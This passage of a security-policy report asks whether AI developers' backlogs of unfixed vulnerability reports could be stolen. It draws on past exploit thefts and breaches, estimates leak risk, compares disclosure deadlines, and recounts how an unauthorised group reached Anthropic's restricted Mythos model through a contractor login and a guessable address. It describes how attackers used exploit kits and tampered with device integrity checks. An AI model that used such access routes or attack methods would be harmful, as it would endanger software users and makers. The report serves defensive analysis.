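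There is some evidence that the tools spread. Williams recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes the US Treasury as saying that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The Treasury didn't name that user in its statement.

Williams's lawyer argued that he had picked the tools least likely to do harm, and that prosecutors could not show he knew a government would get them. Even if that is true, Williams could not control who bought the tools next. He knew this when he sold at least one more, because he had already seen his code with the South Korean broker.

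### Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit with several users

In March 2026, Google described a kit of iPhone exploits that at least three parties had held in turn. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) reports that the kit combined 23 exploits into five complete attack chains, which together covered iPhone software released between September 2019 and December 2023. When somebody opened a web page containing the kit, it identified their iPhone model and software version, then loaded the matching exploits.

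Google first captured parts of the iPhone hacking toolkit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against selected targets. That summer, suspected Russian spies hid it in hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, where it attacked visitors regardless of location. Their version searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing phrases such as "bank account". Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that the security firm iVerify called the campaign the first known mass attack on iPhones.

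Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had patched all of the flaws before Google saw the kit in use. Apple fixed one of the most important in January 2024, thirteen months before Google's first sighting and nearly two years before the scam sites appeared. As with WannaCry, the victims were people running old software. The US government did not order its own agencies to install the patches for three of the flaws until March 2026.

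The kit may have come from Trenchant. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, reported that L3Harris had likely built it. This report relied on two anonymous former employees who knew the company's iPhone tools, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*. The Schneier post also quotes a researcher who saw similarities to code that others had publicly attributed to the US government. Google found comments in native English but did not name a developer, and said it was unclear how the kit had spread.

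This doesn't confirm that Coruna resulted from Williams's thefts. The dates fit, since he was selling exploits from 2022 to 2025, but a legitimate customer could also have leaked the kit or lost it to a hacker.

After Apple's patches, the groups that had used Coruna still had its reusable modules for getting around the iPhone's memory protections, and Google warned that attackers could combine these techniques with newly found flaws. The suspected Russian group has since started using another kit, DarkSword, which exploits six flaws in more recent iPhone software. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen surveillance companies and suspected state hackers use DarkSword against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Google does not say that anyone stole it, and companies may simply be selling it.

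### What the cases have in common

| Case | Owner of the tools | How they got out | When the owner found out | When a patch came | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Brokers | NSA, according to most experts | Unknown | Not public | March 2017 for the main Windows flaws, a month before those exploits leaked | WannaCry and NotPetya |
| Buckeye | NSA, according to most experts | Perhaps copied from an attack | Not public | One and three years after the first known use | Espionage in Asia and Europe |
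| Vault 7 | CIA | An insider | About a year later | Not public for the collection as a whole | The CIA ended some operations |
| Williams | L3Harris Trenchant | An insider | 30 months after the first sale | Not public | Resale to at least one user |
| Coruna | Possibly L3Harris Trenchant | Unknown | Not public | Before Google first saw the kit | Espionage in Ukraine, theft from iPhone users |

The CIA and Trenchant both learned of their losses from outsiders. A year without signs of theft is therefore weak evidence that a collection is safe, particularly if the owner doesn't record who copies what. The true delays before discovery may be longer than these cases suggest. The public learned about these thefts because somebody published the tools, resold them carelessly or attacked large numbers of people. If a spy agency stole a few exploits and used them sparingly, the theft might never appear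 in a table like this one.

The insiders had authorized access to the systems they stole from. An air gap blocks access from the internet, but Williams could carry files out on a hard drive. The CIA had no monitoring that could have shown what its insider copied. Trenchant had systems for detecting theft, but Williams had the widest view of the network, and the company let him oversee the search for the thief.

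Patches would have prevented much of the harm. WannaCry and the Coruna scams hit people who could have updated, but no patch existed for Buckeye's attacks in 2016. A criminal who uses a zero-day against thousands of people soon exposes it, so he has good reason to use old exploits that still work on machines that haven't been updated. Faster updates mainly protect against such criminals, while protection from spies depends on keeping flaws from them or getting those flaws fixed sooner.

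### How well the comparison fits AI developers

The biggest difference in the AI developers' favour is that they say they report the flaws they find, whereas the users of the NSA's tools needed Microsoft not to know about the flaws those tools exploited. Once a developer has reported a flaw, the software's maker can be working on a patch before any theft. If the developer discovers a theft, it also knows which makers to contact and already has the technical descriptions they need, which is much of what the CIA's reviewers found missing.

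That advantage is smaller while repairs are slow, because a thief could still use the flaws in Anthropic's backlog of unpatched reports. But a stolen list would need more work than the NSA's or Coruna's exploits, which were finished products with supporting software and, in Coruna's case, extensive documentation. Most of an AI developer's records probably describe a fault and show how to trigger it, which may do no more than crash a program. Some go further, such as the complete exploit chain that Anthropic's unreleased model built for Chrome. The extra work is also getting cheaper, as Lee's test on Firefox showed.

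The NSA may have lost some exploits to Buckeye because an agency has to send an exploit to an adversary's computer to use it, and the adversary may record it there. AI developers should lose fewer exploits this way, because a developer that wants a flaw fixed can test the exploit on its own machines. But a developer would struggle to copy Trenchant's air gap for a model it sells, because customers have to reach the model over a network. It could keep the most dangerous exploits offline, as Trenchant did, but it would still have to watch the people with access to them.

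The comparison with stolen hacking tools is least reassuring for a stolen model. A stolen tool works only while the flaws it exploits remain unpatched, which is why Operation Zero was willing to pay Williams a monthly fee. Someone with a capable stolen model could use it to repair broken exploits, or to find new flaws when the old ones ran out, without an insider's help.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a thief steals 24 exploits, and that patches disable half of the remaining ones every six months. He has 6 left after a year and one or two after two years. Now suppose he also has a model that produces two new exploits a month, which patches disable at the same rate. The number of working exploits after *t* months is

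24 × 2^(−*t*/*h*) + (*r* × *h* / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*))

where *h* is the time in which patches disable half of any set of exploits, here six months, and *r* is the number of new exploits per month, here two. The first part is what remains of the stolen collection, and the second is what remains of the model's output. After two years the thief has about 18 working exploits instead of one or two, and the number settles near 17 for as long as the model keeps finding flaws at that rate.

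Defenders can lower that number. If patches disabled half the exploits every three months, it would settle near 9. Makers with access to similar models could also reduce *r* by finding and fixing many of the same flaws first. The thief's advantage would be greatest soon after the theft, when few defenders had a comparable model and makers were still working through their existing reports.

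## What happened when lists of unfixed flaws were stolen?

Thieves have also stolen records of flaws from companies that kept them to get the flaws fixed, as AI developers do. The victims were Microsoft in 2013, Mozilla in 2015, the bug-reporting company HackerOne in 2022 and the network equipment maker F5 in 2025. Only Mozilla has said that an attacker probably used a stolen record against its users. As far as the public knows, the other three found no such misuse, but Microsoft and F5 could easily have missed it.

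### Mozilla's ten open flaws

Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, tracks bugs in a database called Bugzilla. Most entries are public, but only certain privileged users can read reports of security flaws that are still dangerous. According to Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015), one of these users had apparently reused their Bugzilla password on another website, and an attacker got it through a data breach at that site. The first confirmed intrusion was in September 2014, though there were hints that the attacker had access a year earlier. Mozilla discovered the intrusion in August 2015.

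Bugzilla's logs showed which entries the attacker had opened and when. Of the 185 non-public entries, 110 were confidential for reasons unrelated to software security, 22 described minor flaws and 53 described severe ones. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the severe flaws in the released version of Firefox when the attacker read about them, but the other ten were still usable.

One way to measure the exposure is to add up, across all ten flaws, the days between the attacker reading about a flaw and Mozilla fixing it. This gives a total in flaw-days. Mozilla gave exact figures for three of the flaws and ranges for the rest.

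| Severe flaws | Days each stayed open after the attacker read about it | Flaw-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Less than 7 | 0 to 14 |
| 5 | 7 to 36 | 35 to 180 |
| 1 | 131 | 131 |
| 1 | 157 | 157 |
| 1 | 335 | 335 |
| **10** | | **658 to 817** |

Three slow repairs account for at least three quarters of the total flaw-days. If Mozilla had fixed every severe flaw within 30 days of the attacker reading about it, the total would have been between 125 and 254, at least two thirds lower.

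But Mozilla believes the attacker used a different flaw, which was open for less than 36 days and so contributed at most about 5% of the total flaw-days. An attack using it collected private data from Firefox users who visited a news site in Russia, and Mozilla patched the flaw on 6 August 2015. Flaw-days measure how much opportunity a thief had, but a thief can do harm with one flaw within days.

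The attacker must have read about the flaw used in that attack after 1 July 2015, nine or ten months after the first confirmed intrusion. If Mozilla had noticed the intruder and closed the account by the end of June, the attacker would not have found that flaw in Bugzilla. Fixing the three oldest flaws faster would have reduced the exposure far more, but it would not have prevented this attack.

A Mozilla engineer's post, *On the Right Fix, and Why the Bugzilla Breach Made Me Proud* (bholley, 2016), suggests that the loss could have been worse. According to the post, the attacker had searched Bugzilla for *confused deputy* flaws, in which an attacker tricks a trusted part of a program into misusing its privileges. Mozilla had spent a year, starting in October 2013, changing Firefox so that this type of mistake would be harmless by default. A thief who reads about one flaw can often find similar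 ones, but these changes would have made those harmless too. The post is about its author's own project, and ordinary repairs presumably account for some of the 43 flaws that were already fixed.

Only two of the severe flaws were still open when Mozilla discovered the breach. The one that lasted 335 days was probably among them, because if the attacker first read about it in September 2014 or later, Mozilla can't have fixed it before August 2015. A new version of Firefox, released on 27 August, fixed the remaining flaws.

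### Microsoft's inconclusive search

In early 2013, a skilled hacking group that researchers call Morpho or Wild Neutron used a flaw in Java to break into employees' Macs at several technology companies, including Apple, Facebook and Twitter. At Microsoft, the group also reached the internal database of flaws in the company's own products, including Windows. Microsoft said nothing publicly about the theft of these records. Reuters' *BACK IN 2013* (2017) reported it more than four years later, based on interviews with five former employees, who said that little more than a password protected the database.

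Reuters does not say how many flaws there were, so nobody outside Microsoft can work out a total like Mozilla's. The former employees thought Microsoft had fixed the flaws within months. In February 2013 Microsoft announced that it had found malicious software on "a small number of computers", but did not mention the database. Senior officials at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security told Reuters they had not known about it.

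Microsoft looked for signs of misuse by comparing the dates of break-ins at other organisations with the dates when flaws entered the database and when it patched them. Attackers had used some of the flaws, but Microsoft concluded that they could have learned of them elsewhere. Two people who still worked there in 2017 said the company stood by this conclusion. Three of the five former employees said the study had too little data to settle the question.

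Their objection is a good one. Microsoft relied on automated crash reports to tell when attacks had begun, but a well-made exploit usually doesn't crash the program it attacks, and the organisations most worth spying on are the least likely to let their computers send such reports. Microsoft could therefore have found nothing even if the thieves had used the database heavily.

How much a fruitless search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to find misuse. Let *q* be the probability of misuse before the search and *d* the chance that the search would detect it. If the search finds nothing, the probability of misuse becomes

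*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

Suppose that *q* is 50%. If a search with a 90% chance of detecting misuse found nothing, the probability would fall to about 9%. If the search had only a 10% chance of detecting misuse, the probability would fall to about 47%. These numbers are invented, but searching crash reports is probably closer to the second case when the attackers are skilled spies.

### An insider at HackerOne

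HackerOne runs *bug bounty* programmes, in which companies pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. It therefore holds reports about many companies' products, much as an AI developer does. On 22 June 2022 a customer told HackerOne that someone using the name "rzlr" had contacted the customer outside the platform and reported a flaw in intimidating language. The report resembled one the customer had already received. The customer doubted that this was a coincidence, although The Stack notes that two researchers often find the same flaw.

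The customer was right. A HackerOne employee had been reading researchers' reports and sending them to the companies concerned under another name to collect a second payment. Investigators found that only one person had opened all the suspicious reports, according to Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain*. They also traced payments to an account that the employee had created. According to Security Affairs, the employee had access to HackerOne's systems from 4 April to 23 June and was dismissed on 30 June.

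The employee had contacted seven customers. Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people’s bounties* (2022) reports that none of the flaws are thought to have ended up in exploits. HackerOne had better evidence than Microsoft did, because it knew who the thief was, which reports the thief had opened, and that the motive was bounty money, which depends on telling the maker about the flaw. It would still be hard to rule out that the employee also sold a copy to someone else.

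HackerOne quickly identified the culprit from its logs, but only after a customer complained. If an employee had quietly sold the same reports to an exploit broker, customers would have had nothing to complain about. HackerOne seems to have recognised this. Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* quotes its plans to hire more staff to deal with insider threats and to build systems that would flag unusual access to reports.

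### F5 and the flaw that was worse than it looked

F5's BIG-IP devices manage traffic at the edge of many corporate and government networks, so a flaw in one can give an attacker a way into the systems behind it. On 9 August 2025 the company discovered intruders in its systems. It told the public in a regulatory filing on 15 October that the intruders had taken parts of BIG-IP's source code and information about undisclosed flaws that its engineers were working on. A senior US official warned of potentially "catastrophic" compromises, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025).

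Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) says that the intruders had links to China and had been inside F5's systems for at least 12 months. F5 didn't say in its public account how many flaws they learned about. Some of those flaws could have been exposed for a year before F5 noticed the theft, and for up to 67 more days while its engineers prepared patches.

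F5 released the patches on the day it announced the theft. Daily Security Review's *F5 Admits Hackers Stole BIG-IP Source Code and Undisclosed Vulnerabilities* reports that CISA gave federal civilian agencies a week to install them. On 22 October, F5's security chief said in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that customers had downloaded the new versions 24,000 times and that F5 had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws in the stolen files.

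That assurance looked weaker in March 2026, when F5 announced that attackers were using a flaw it had patched the previous October to run commands on BIG-IP devices without logging in. The flaw was in Access Policy Manager, the part of BIG-IP that controls who can reach an organisation's applications. F5 had thought that an attacker could use it only to stop the device working. NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* shows the severity score rising from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10.

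It is unclear whether the attackers learned of this flaw from the stolen files. Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* says that they appear to have used the stolen material. The timing suggests this too, and someone with the source code would have been well placed to notice that the flaw was worse than F5 thought. But once the patch was out, anybody could have worked backwards from it, as in the Inkwell example. F5's advisory does not give the date of the first attack, which would help to decide between these explanations. An attack before 15 October would point strongly to the theft, while a later one would fit either explanation.

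Customers who installed the October patches promptly may have escaped harm. Others waited, perhaps partly because the original rating made the flaw look less urgent. In April 2026, ThaiCERT's *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online* (2026) reported a count of more than 14,000 vulnerable systems from the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for them. By September the foundation's figure was 795, according to Ankura (2026), though the two counts may not measure exactly the same thing.

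A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Ankura describes malicious software, probably installed through this flaw, that can survive an upgrade. Some of the intruders' tools ran only in memory and left the usual files unchanged. F5 found that attackers had also tampered with the program that checks whether a device is intact, so a clean result from it would be weak evidence that the device was safe.

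Stolen source code remains a problem for longer than a stolen list because a thief can search the code for flaws that F5 never knew about. In September 2026, attackers were exploiting a new zero-day in the same part of BIG-IP. According to The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026), the flaw affected two of the versions that F5 had released after the theft, on devices with a particular configuration. Neither F5's nor CISA's record of the flaw names the attackers, who could have found it without the stolen code.

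### Which responses shortened the exposure

Once a thief knew about a flaw, only a fix shortened the time he could use it. Mozilla's release of 27 August fixed the last of its ten flaws. F5 also released patches, but its customers had to install them on their own devices, and thousands apparently took months to do so.

Changing passwords and narrowing access limit what an intruder can read next. Mozilla reset the passwords of all privileged users, required them to use two-factor authentication, and reduced the number of these users and what each could see. Microsoft separated its database from the rest of the corporate network and added a second login check. These measures didn't make the stolen information less useful, but they might have kept the thieves out if they had been in place earlier.

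Better logins protect a database only if the software enforces them. About two weeks after Mozilla's announcement, another company disclosed a flaw in Bugzilla that could give an outsider access to private reports. Rapid7's *Bugzilla Privileged Bug Disclosure (CVE-2015-4499)* (2015) urged organisations that ran their own copies with email-based permissions to patch them that day.

Public notice helps most when users have a patch to install. Mozilla told the public only after it had fixed every flaw the attacker could have used. F5 also had its patches ready, but for the 67 days before its announcement, customers did not know they might need to watch their devices more closely. Microsoft's silence may not have delayed its patches, but it left other organisations with no reason to check whether the thieves had used the flaws against them.

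AI developers are in a harder position than Mozilla, Microsoft or F5, which could repair their own products. If a thief copied an AI developer's list, the developer would have to ask hundreds of other software makers, many of them volunteers, to hurry. Even if makers fixed every flaw within 30 days, the theft of all 4,458 reports in Anthropic's November backlog could create up to about 134,000 flaw-days of exposure, more than 160 times Mozilla's. The comparison is rough, because Mozilla's figure covers only severe flaws in one very popular program, while Anthropic's list includes milder ones in many programs.

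HackerOne could not repair its customers' products either, but it used its logs to identify the customers whose reports the employee had opened, and contacted them. An AI developer with equally good logs could ask makers to start by fixing the flaws the thief had read about. Without such logs, it would have to treat the whole list as stolen.

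## Does sharing flaw reports make theft likelier?

Sharing a report makes theft more likely, because a thief can take it from anyone who holds a copy. AI developers share their findings anyway, since they can't repair other people's software. Telling the people who can fix a flaw usually lowers the overall danger, because attackers may find an unfixed flaw on their own. The case for telling anyone else is weaker and depends on how much sooner users get the fix as a result.

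### Who receives the reports

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had sent its 5,087 reports to 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports. Some maintainers fix flaws without replying, but many of the other 1,452 reports may still be unread, leaving the flaws unfixed and the reports in mailboxes where a thief could find them.

Several people usually handle a report before it reaches the software's maker. Anthropic had three researchers check the first flaw that Claude found in Firefox before filing it in Bugzilla, a database that an intruder had read in 2014 and 2015. While they did this, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. A Mozilla researcher then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each finding. This got the flaws to Mozilla's engineers sooner but also put more of them in one place.

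OpenAI prefers to report a flaw to the maker's security address or through GitHub's private reporting, and by default it avoids public bug trackers. It restricts access to the mailing list it uses for these reports. Even so, a security engineer reviews each report, a programme manager keeps the records, and someone checks whether OpenAI uses the faulty product itself. If it does, other OpenAI teams get involved too.

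Some makers of AI products have no channel for receiving flaw reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) found no disclosure policy at 96 of 264 companies that sell AI products. Someone who finds a flaw in one of those 96 companies' products has to try an ordinary contact address or go through a third party, and either way, more people might see the report.

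The six outside firms that check Anthropic's findings hold data on many more flaws than a typical project does. They had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, or about a thousand each if they split the work evenly. Only 1,862 of their reports had gone to maintainers, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report the rest. Maintainers may therefore have been unaware of up to 4,147 flaws that Anthropic and one of the firms knew about. Anthropic had taken on the risk of sharing those flaws without bringing them any closer to a fix.

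The partners in Project Glasswing have their own lists of flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), they found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, compared with 5,500 that Anthropic identified in open-source software between April and October. It is unclear how many of the 129,000 remain unfixed. A partner can fix a flaw in its own product without telling anyone, which is the safest arrangement, but it has to report a flaw in someone else's component to that component's maker.

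At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that they had asked for this themselves, partly because they feared that attackers would target them if their involvement became known. In May 2026 Anthropic began letting them share findings with outsiders, including open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure standards. Lawmakers and others had argued that the secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* adds that financial regulators had privately made a similar case. Both sides had a point, because a small bank can't protect itself from a flaw it has never heard of, but a large bank that shares its findings has less control over who sees them.

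### The chance of at least one leak

The formula for rediscovery also works for leaks. If *n* organisations hold flaw reports and each independently has a chance *p* of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2% and there are 50 organisations, roughly the number of Glasswing partners in May, the chance is about 64%. With five organisations it is about 10%. The 2% is invented, because nobody has published good estimates of *p* for the organisations that receive AI developers' reports.

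Real organisations aren't equally careful. Suppose 49 of the 50 each have a 0.5% chance of a leak and the last, which shares one password among its staff, has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one leak is then about 37%. Removing the careless organisation lowers it to 22%, while removing any one of the others leaves it at about 37%. A developer would reduce its risk more by finding its least careful recipient than by cutting recipients at random.

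Leaks aren't independent either. Many maintainers receive reports through GitHub, and others may share an email provider, so one break-in could expose many of them. In the extreme case, all 50 organisations depend on one service with a 2% chance of a breach each year. The chance of any leak falls from 64% to 2%, but a breach would give the thief every organisation's reports. On average, one organisation is exposed per year in both cases.

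The formula also gives every leak equal weight. But a thief who broke into an average open-source project would find seven or eight of Anthropic's reports, perhaps including some on flaws already fixed, while one of the outside firms might have a thousand.

### What a faster fix is worth

For a single flaw, what matters is how many organisations know about it and for how long. An attacker may also discover it without any leak. If *r* is the chance that an attacker does so in a year, and the flaw stays usable for *t* years, the chance that an attacker gets it one way or the other is

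1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ × (1 − *r*)ᵗ

In the table, *p* stays at 2% and *r* is 30%, which is also an invented figure. The 150 days run from the discovery of Inkwell's flaw to the hospital's update.

| Who knows about the flaw | How long it stays usable | Chance of a leak | Chance of a leak or rediscovery by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 5 years | 10% | 85% |
| 5 organisations | 150 days | 4% | 17% |
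| 50 organisations | 150 days | 34% | 43% |
| 50 organisations | 50 days | 13% | 17% |

Keeping the flaw to itself is by far the developer's worst option here, even though it leaves the fewest people to monitor. Telling a handful of organisations that can fix the flaw cuts the danger to a fifth of that level. Telling another 45 more than doubles the remaining danger, unless they help get the fix to users in about 50 days instead of 150. Companies that ship the faulty code in their own products might shorten that time, but those that merely want to know about the flaw don't.

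The more often attackers rediscover flaws, the easier it is to justify telling more people about them. If *r* were 90%, the extra recipients would only have to cut the 150 days to about 109.

Some evidence suggests that rediscovery has become common. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let shoppers at an online store pay nothing. The store told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Google, in *Expanding Transparency*, says it now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports about its products as in 2023. Neither figure measures *r*. Anand chose a striking example, and an increase in the number of people sending reports to Google would by itself produce more duplicates. Reports also come from people who want flaws fixed, and nobody can count the attackers who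 find a flaw and say nothing.

A secret flaw can become public without a theft, as happened in spring 2026. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had found a flaw in Linux, later called Dirty Frag, and agreed to keep it secret for five days while the organisations that package Linux for users prepared patches. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same type of flaw published it. None of the organisations had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. If those other people had been criminals who kept the flaw to themselves, Kim might reasonably have suspected that one of the organisations he had told had leaked it.

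### Three approaches to deadlines

A developer that reports a flaw also has to decide how long to keep it secret. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, popularised the 90-day limit. It replaced its rules on 13 November 2026 (Help Net Security, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026), and Anthropic announced its own changes three days later. OpenAI's policy dates from September 2025.

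| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google's Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | No fixed limit | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| If attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days, with up to 7 more on request | May publish without the maker's consent | A separate Google policy applies, with a 7-day limit |
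| If the maker fixes it in time | Full details usually 30 days after the fix | Usually publishes only with the maker's consent | Full details at the deadline |
| If the maker doesn't respond | Tries an outside coordinator, after 15 days from January 2027 | May tell coordinators, governments or the public | Publishes at the deadline |

Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a fix before publishing a flaw's details, so that users could install the fix. In the examples in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the details of a flaw fixed on day 47 came out on day 77, and those of a flaw fixed on day 83 came out on day 113. Now both would come out on day 90, which would give the faster maker's users 43 days to update instead of 30, but the slower maker's users only seven. Under the 30-day limit that starts in 2028, the details would be public 17 days before the first fix and 53 days before the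 second, unless the makers sped up.

Project Zero argues that the extra month no longer protects anyone because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Anand's experience supports this, as he used a language model to turn patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. But he already knew how to write exploits, and publishing full details could still help attackers who lack that skill.

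Anthropic gives makers less time to fix more serious flaws, while Project Zero sets the same limit for every flaw it reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* quotes Project Zero's reasoning that severity affects a flaw's "impact on users" but not how likely attackers are to find it. That may be true of attackers who are searching for flaws, but a thief with a stolen list can choose the worst ones. A maker with more reports than it can handle should also fix the worst flaws first, and Anthropic's shorter deadlines encourage this. Project Zero says it reports only fairly serious flaws, so the disagreement matters less than it seems.

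OpenAI's approach puts the least pressure on makers. It avoids publishing an unfixed flaw just because a deadline has passed, but a slow maker has less reason to hurry, and the record of the flaw stays useful to a thief for as long as the maker delays.

Google Project Zero (2019) offers some evidence that disclosure deadlines work. One software company responded 40% faster over seven years, and another issued security updates twice as often. Project Zero chose these examples itself, and the companies may have improved for other reasons. It did enforce its deadlines, extending only 10 of 2,103.

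Anthropic has been more lenient. In June, VulnCheck counted ten flaws that had passed the company's 90-day limit without Anthropic publishing the details. In November, Anthropic gave makers another 30 days for serious flaws that were already overdue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Publishing the details instead would have let attackers learn about a large number of unfixed flaws in volunteer-run projects without having to steal the information. Still, makers may take the new 30-day limit less seriously if Anthropic doesn't enforce it.

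The new limits also won't cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, so some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check may have no deadline.

Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden move to a 30-day limit could expose unfixed flaws and push them to fix the flaws it reports before more serious ones reported by others. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". Project Zero responded to the makers' concerns by delaying its limit until 2028. Anthropic's limit starts a year earlier, and many of its reports go to volunteers, who are the least able to speed up. Anthropic does promise to send a suggested fix where it can and to agree on a pace with projects before sending them many reports.

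### Telling the public that a flaw exists

Project Zero has also tried announcing flaws without describing them. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it publicly named the maker and the product within about a week of reporting a flaw, and gave the date the details would come out. The trial included Big Sleep, an AI flaw-finding system that Project Zero runs with Google DeepMind.

Project Zero's trial of early notices was meant to help companies that build other people's code into their products. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, explained that a chip maker might fix a driver long before the companies that use it pass the fix on to their customers. Willis described the notices as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". They prompt companies to ask the chip maker about a fix, and let the public see how long each step takes.

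That was a fair description in 2025, but it is less reassuring now that a programmer's AI agents have found an unpublished flaw starting from a rough idea of what it concerned. An attacker can learn where to point a model from a notice that names one small product, but would learn very little from a notice about something as large as Windows. Anthropic avoids this problem by withholding the project's name from its ledger, but then a company that relies on the project can't tell from the ledger that it should prepare for an update.

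### Coordinators and governments

When a maker ignores a report, a developer can ask a coordination centre for help. The centre may know whom to contact, and it can warn many makers together when they all use the same faulty code. But the centre then holds the report too. If Anthropic passed all 1,452 unanswered reports to one centre, that centre would hold a long list of mostly unfixed flaws that it could not repair itself. Sharing the reports would be worth the risk only if makers answered the centre more often than they answered Anthropic.

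OpenAI reserves the right, in certain circumstances, to share a report without the maker's consent with CISA, national computer emergency teams (CERTs), and similar bodies inside and outside the United States. These organisations collect and pass on warnings. OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict what they may do with a report or whom they may tell.

Whom a developer tells first matters because a government may want to exploit a flaw rather than have it fixed, as the NSA did with flaws in Windows. Officials who hear first could be tempted to delay telling the software's maker. If the developer tells the maker first, the government can exploit the flaw only until the patch arrives.

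Governments sometimes need to be told about flaws early, as with the cryptographic discoveries of late 2026, because their agencies run many of the systems that have to change. Financial regulators also have a reason to be told early, since a flaw in software that many banks share could affect all of them at once. But a regulator could often do its job knowing only which product is at risk and when a fix is due. If the notice left out the steps for reproducing the flaw, a thief who stole it would still have to find the flaw.

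## How have AI developers been breached so far?

AI developers have lost control of an unreleased model, source code and thousands of internal files, but nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. In the best-documented cases, outsiders got in through a contractor or found something the developer had exposed by mistake. Much of the detail comes from Anthropic because it publishes long reports on its own failures, so the number of Anthropic cases doesn't mean its competitors are safer.

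### The Discord group and Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said only vetted organisations could use it. A small unauthorised group gained access the same day. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April, and most other coverage that week relied on its account.

The group collected information about unreleased AI models in a private channel on Discord, a chat service. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used this person's login to enter a system that Anthropic reserved for outside vendors.

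The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the users found Mythos by guessing its web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that they used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models.

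An address that follows a pattern is easy to guess for anyone who knows the pattern. If, hypothetically, each address combined one of ten model names, one of ten version numbers and one of three endings, there would be only 300 addresses to try. A well-designed system would also check whether the person asking is allowed to use that model. Either this system did not check, or the contractor's account had more access than the job required.

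The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that it could use Mythos, but they can't show everything it had done with the model over the previous two weeks. Bloomberg's source said the group had avoided cybersecurity work and asked for harmless things such as simple websites. The group reportedly described its motive as curiosity. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group kept to harmless requests because they were less likely to attract Anthropic's attention. Both could be true, and a spy with the same access would also have had reason to make harmless requests at first.

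The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the source also claimed the group had access to several other unreleased Anthropic models. The published accounts describe no demonstration of those models.

Anthropic confirmed much less at the time, saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had so far detected no breach outside the vendor's environment and no damage to its own systems. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* notes that nobody had publicly identified the vendor.

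David Lindner, the head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at Project Glasswing's partner companies could use the model. His reasoning matches the formula for leaks. But as far as the public knows, this leak came from a vendor that helped Anthropic develop its models and was not one of the partners.

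Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. This is a guess, because Lindner offered no evidence that a spy agency had recruited a contractor, though that would have been easier than breaking into Anthropic.

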